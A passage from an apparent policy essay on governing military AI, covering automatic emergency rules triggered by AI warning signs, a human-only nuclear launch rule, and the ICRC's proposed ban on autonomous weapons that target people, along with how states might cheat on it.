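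Sarma and colleagues are sceptical of automatic triggers. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Meaningful thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and when AI crosses one, people disagree about whether it matters.

The best reply is to have the emergency rule take effect automatically, while letting ministers suspend it by a public vote if the sign proved misleading. They could still judge the circumstances, but they could no longer block the rule by doing nothing. The sign should lead to restraint and talks, not a military alert, because a frightened rival might otherwise use it to decide when to attempt sabotage.

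A warning is useful only if the rule for responding to it is ready. In the illustrative rapid take-off, a warning after one year would leave three years before entrenchment. That would be too short for a treaty that takes 10 years to conclude, but ample for a rule that governments had already agreed on.

### Measures that must come before entrenchment

Some limits become much harder to impose once armies have built their tactics and training around a weapon. The easiest limit to justify is a rule that only a person may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A mistake could be catastrophic, and the rule would require little change because no government is known to have given that decision to AI.

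For conventional weapons, the best candidate is the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Like the laser protocol, it would forbid one use of a technology and allow others. Drones could still finish an attack on a target a pilot had chosen, and automatic defences could still shoot down missiles. The ban would forbid attacks like the one near Bakhmut, in which drones reportedly attacked everything they saw. But it would not cover a drone that searched for propane tanks and killed people nearby, as Ukraine believes happened in Zaporizhzhia. Preventing that would require further limits on where and for how long such drones may search.

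The most serious objection to the ban is that a country could obey it in peacetime and install the forbidden software when war began. The software might differ only slightly from a program that recognises vehicles, and the country's enemies might not discover it until it was killing their soldiers.

No treaty can rule this out, but the ban would still make cheating less useful. An army can rely less on a weapon it cannot openly test or train with, and captured drones might expose the violation soon after the first attacks. Countries that complied could keep developing jammers and other defences against autonomous drones. The treaty could also let them suspend the ban against a country that an independent laboratory had caught cheating. Suspending it would weaken the protection of soldiers and civilians in a long war, but without such a clause, countries that expect to fight a cheater might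 never join.
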